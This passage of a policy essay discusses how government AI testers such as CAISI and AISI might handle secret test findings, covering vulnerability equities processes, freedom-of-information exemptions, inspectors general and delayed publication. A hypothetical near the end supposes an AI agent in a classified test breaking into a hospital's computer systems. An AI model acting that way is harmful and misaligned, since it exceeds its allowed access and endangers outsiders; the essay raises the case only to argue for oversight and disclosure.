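In the American process, an agency submits a flaw and the other agencies have five business days to object to its recommendation. If they cannot agree, the board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Both countries presume by default that they will disclose the flaw.

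The best-known failure happened before the charter. The NSA had reportedly used a tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before hackers obtained the tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the hackers published the tool in April. In May, criminals or spies used it to spread the WannaCry attack, which forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. An agency that keeps a flaw secret is assuming that nobody else will find it or steal it.

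Critics also object to who runs the processes. The NSA, which uses software flaws, manages the American secretariat, and the British process operates within GCHQ. The American charter is a policy, so a president can change it without Congress. It also lets agreements with companies or foreign governments prevent disclosure. A similar exception for AI could cover almost every finding about an unreleased model, because nearly all such findings come from tests done under an agreement.

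The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to the first figures published under a reporting law that Congress passed in 2019. The board had also considered ten of them in earlier years, which suggests that the yearly reviews sometimes lead to disclosure. But the government did not publish how many flaws it kept secret, so the public cannot tell what share it disclosed. The share would be 91 per cent if the government considered 43 flaws, and 10 per cent if it considered 390.

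An equities process for AI tests would need different members. CAISI should have a vote, along with a health agency when the finding concerns biology and CISA when companies need to defend themselves. One member should have the job of arguing for publication, since every other member may have a reason to prefer silence. The NSA should give evidence but not run the secretariat, because it might want to use a weakness in a foreign model.

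The board should also decide separately on each part of a finding. It might withhold a model's name for 90 days and an attack method for longer, but disclose immediately that the incident happened. Equities boards usually choose between telling a vendor and telling nobody, whereas an AI tester can choose among several audiences. The tester should warn the developer and victims before the board meets, so that a disagreement among agencies does not leave anyone in danger.

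### What the law lets testers withhold

Freedom-of-information laws give the public a right to ask for records, with exemptions for security and business secrets. To withhold an exempt record in the United States, an agency must also show that disclosure would foreseeably harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure. It must still release any harmless part that it can reasonably separate. Democracy Forward (2025) relied on both rules in a request about the White House ballroom.

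The exemption for confidential business information covers what an agency obtained from a company. If OpenAI gave CAISI a description of an unreleased filter, CAISI could probably withhold it. If CAISI's own staff saw the filter fail, the observation came from the government, although the agency might have to remove passages that revealed how the filter worked. However, when a federal laboratory works with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard type of contract, it can protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years. A developer could therefore gain years of secrecy by choosing that type of contract.

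The law also depends on which agency does the test. A 1959 statute lets the NSA refuse to disclose even unclassified information about its activities. Moving an evaluation from CAISI to the NSA could therefore keep it from the public without anyone showing that the result was dangerous. Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make NSA review compulsory, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), so the bill would need its own rule on reporting incidents. FOIA does not cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the president, which is one reason it matters whether CAISI's officials move there.

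Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI because the institute belongs to a government department. The department can withhold information to safeguard national security or to prevent harm to commercial interests, but in both cases it has to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A requester who disagrees can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. A minister can certify that the security exemption applies, but the requester can challenge that certificate too.

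Two other British exemptions do not require that weighing. One covers information that the department received in confidence, if disclosing it would give someone grounds to sue. This could protect a developer's technical documents but probably not AISI's own observations. It also wouldn't automatically protect an access agreement, because a tribunal decided in 2006 that a contract between an airport's owner and Ryanair was not information that one side had received from the other.

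The second covers information that came from or relates to GCHQ or the other security agencies. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, on the day it discovered the July incident. A request for that briefing would probably fail even if it contained nothing sensitive. AISI should therefore keep its own factual record of an incident separate from its correspondence with the centre, so that briefing the centre first does not make the whole account secret.

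Even a successful FOIA request can take too long. Protect Democracy argued that new models were passing through the secret review every few weeks, so records released after an ordinary lawsuit would describe rules that no longer mattered. FOIA helps historians and journalists check what a tester did during an incident, but a company that needs to search its logs this week cannot wait for a judge. A requester also has to know what to ask for. NASA's pilot survey became a scandal because reporters knew it existed, but they might not know that an unpublished incident had happened.

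### Substitutes for publication

**Legislators can receive a secret briefing.** They can question the tester, compare its account with the developer's and change the law. But a legislator who hears something alarming may be unable to tell voters or ask an independent expert about it. Officials may also brief only the leaders of a few committees. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee reads classified material and publishes reports with asterisks marking deleted passages. Its main job is to oversee the intelligence agencies, and AISI belongs to the science department, so the committee might need the government's agreement to examine the institute's secret findings.

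**An inspector general can check the records.** Inspectors general are watchdogs within American government departments who can demand documents and interview staff. The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out whether CAISI warned the victims of an incident, whether the developer objected and whether officials changed the conclusions. This would address the critics' concerns better than a briefing, because the inspector doesn't have to rely on what officials choose to present. But the president can remove inspectors general. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, and a federal judge later found the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors.

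The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the government's testing standards. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not rely on AI developers for funding. They could judge whether a capability result was sound, which an inspector general might not be able to do. But they depend on government contracts, so they are better suited to checking a measurement than to criticising the department that pays them.

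**A tester can publish counts without describing any incident.** It should report how many tests it ran, how many incidents of each kind it found, how many remain secret and how long it has withheld the oldest. It should also say whether it has warned every victim it could identify. Without the number of tests and the number of secret incidents, readers would have the same difficulty as with the 39 software flaws.

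Small counts could identify a company, so the tester might give ranges such as "one to four". American law already allows companies to use ranges when they report how many secret national security demands they receive. Counts are easy to produce, and legislators could use them to see whether secrecy was becoming routine. But customers could not learn from them which product failed, and a tester could keep the figures low by defining incidents narrowly.

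When American officials classify something, they normally have to set a date or event for its release, and the default is ten years. That is far too long for most AI findings, because a model may be obsolete within a year and other developers' models may soon have the same ability. A better rule would release the finding after 90 days unless a senior official gives written reasons for renewing the secrecy. A capability finding should also become public when a freely available model reaches the same level, because naming the first model would then be little help to someone looking for a model to steal.

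An expiry date is only useful if somebody enforces it. The pause on CAISI's reports was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, but nobody publicly defined when implementation would be complete. The inspector general should receive every withheld report on the day the tester finishes it, along with its scheduled release date. If officials neither release the report by that date nor renew the secrecy, the inspector general should tell Congress.

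These measures work best together. Suppose an agent in a classified test breaks into a regional hospital's computer systems and reveals an ability that the government considers secret. The tester sends the hospital an unclassified warning that day and gives the full report to the inspector general and the responsible legislators. The quarterly count includes one more incident that affected outsiders. After 90 days, the tester publishes what happened to the hospital, even if officials extend the secrecy of the model's name and the method.

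A tester ordered not to publish should ask for the order in writing. The order should identify the official who issued it, the legal basis, the material it covers and the date it ends. Staff can then publish everything outside it, such as their own mistakes in setting up a test. If the official refuses to write it down, the tester should record the conversation and tell the inspector general. Employees who believe officials are hiding a danger can also go to the inspector general or Congress, and American law gives them some protection from retaliation. It does not protect those who give classified information to a journalist, so the tester should explain the lawful routes to staff before anyone needs them.
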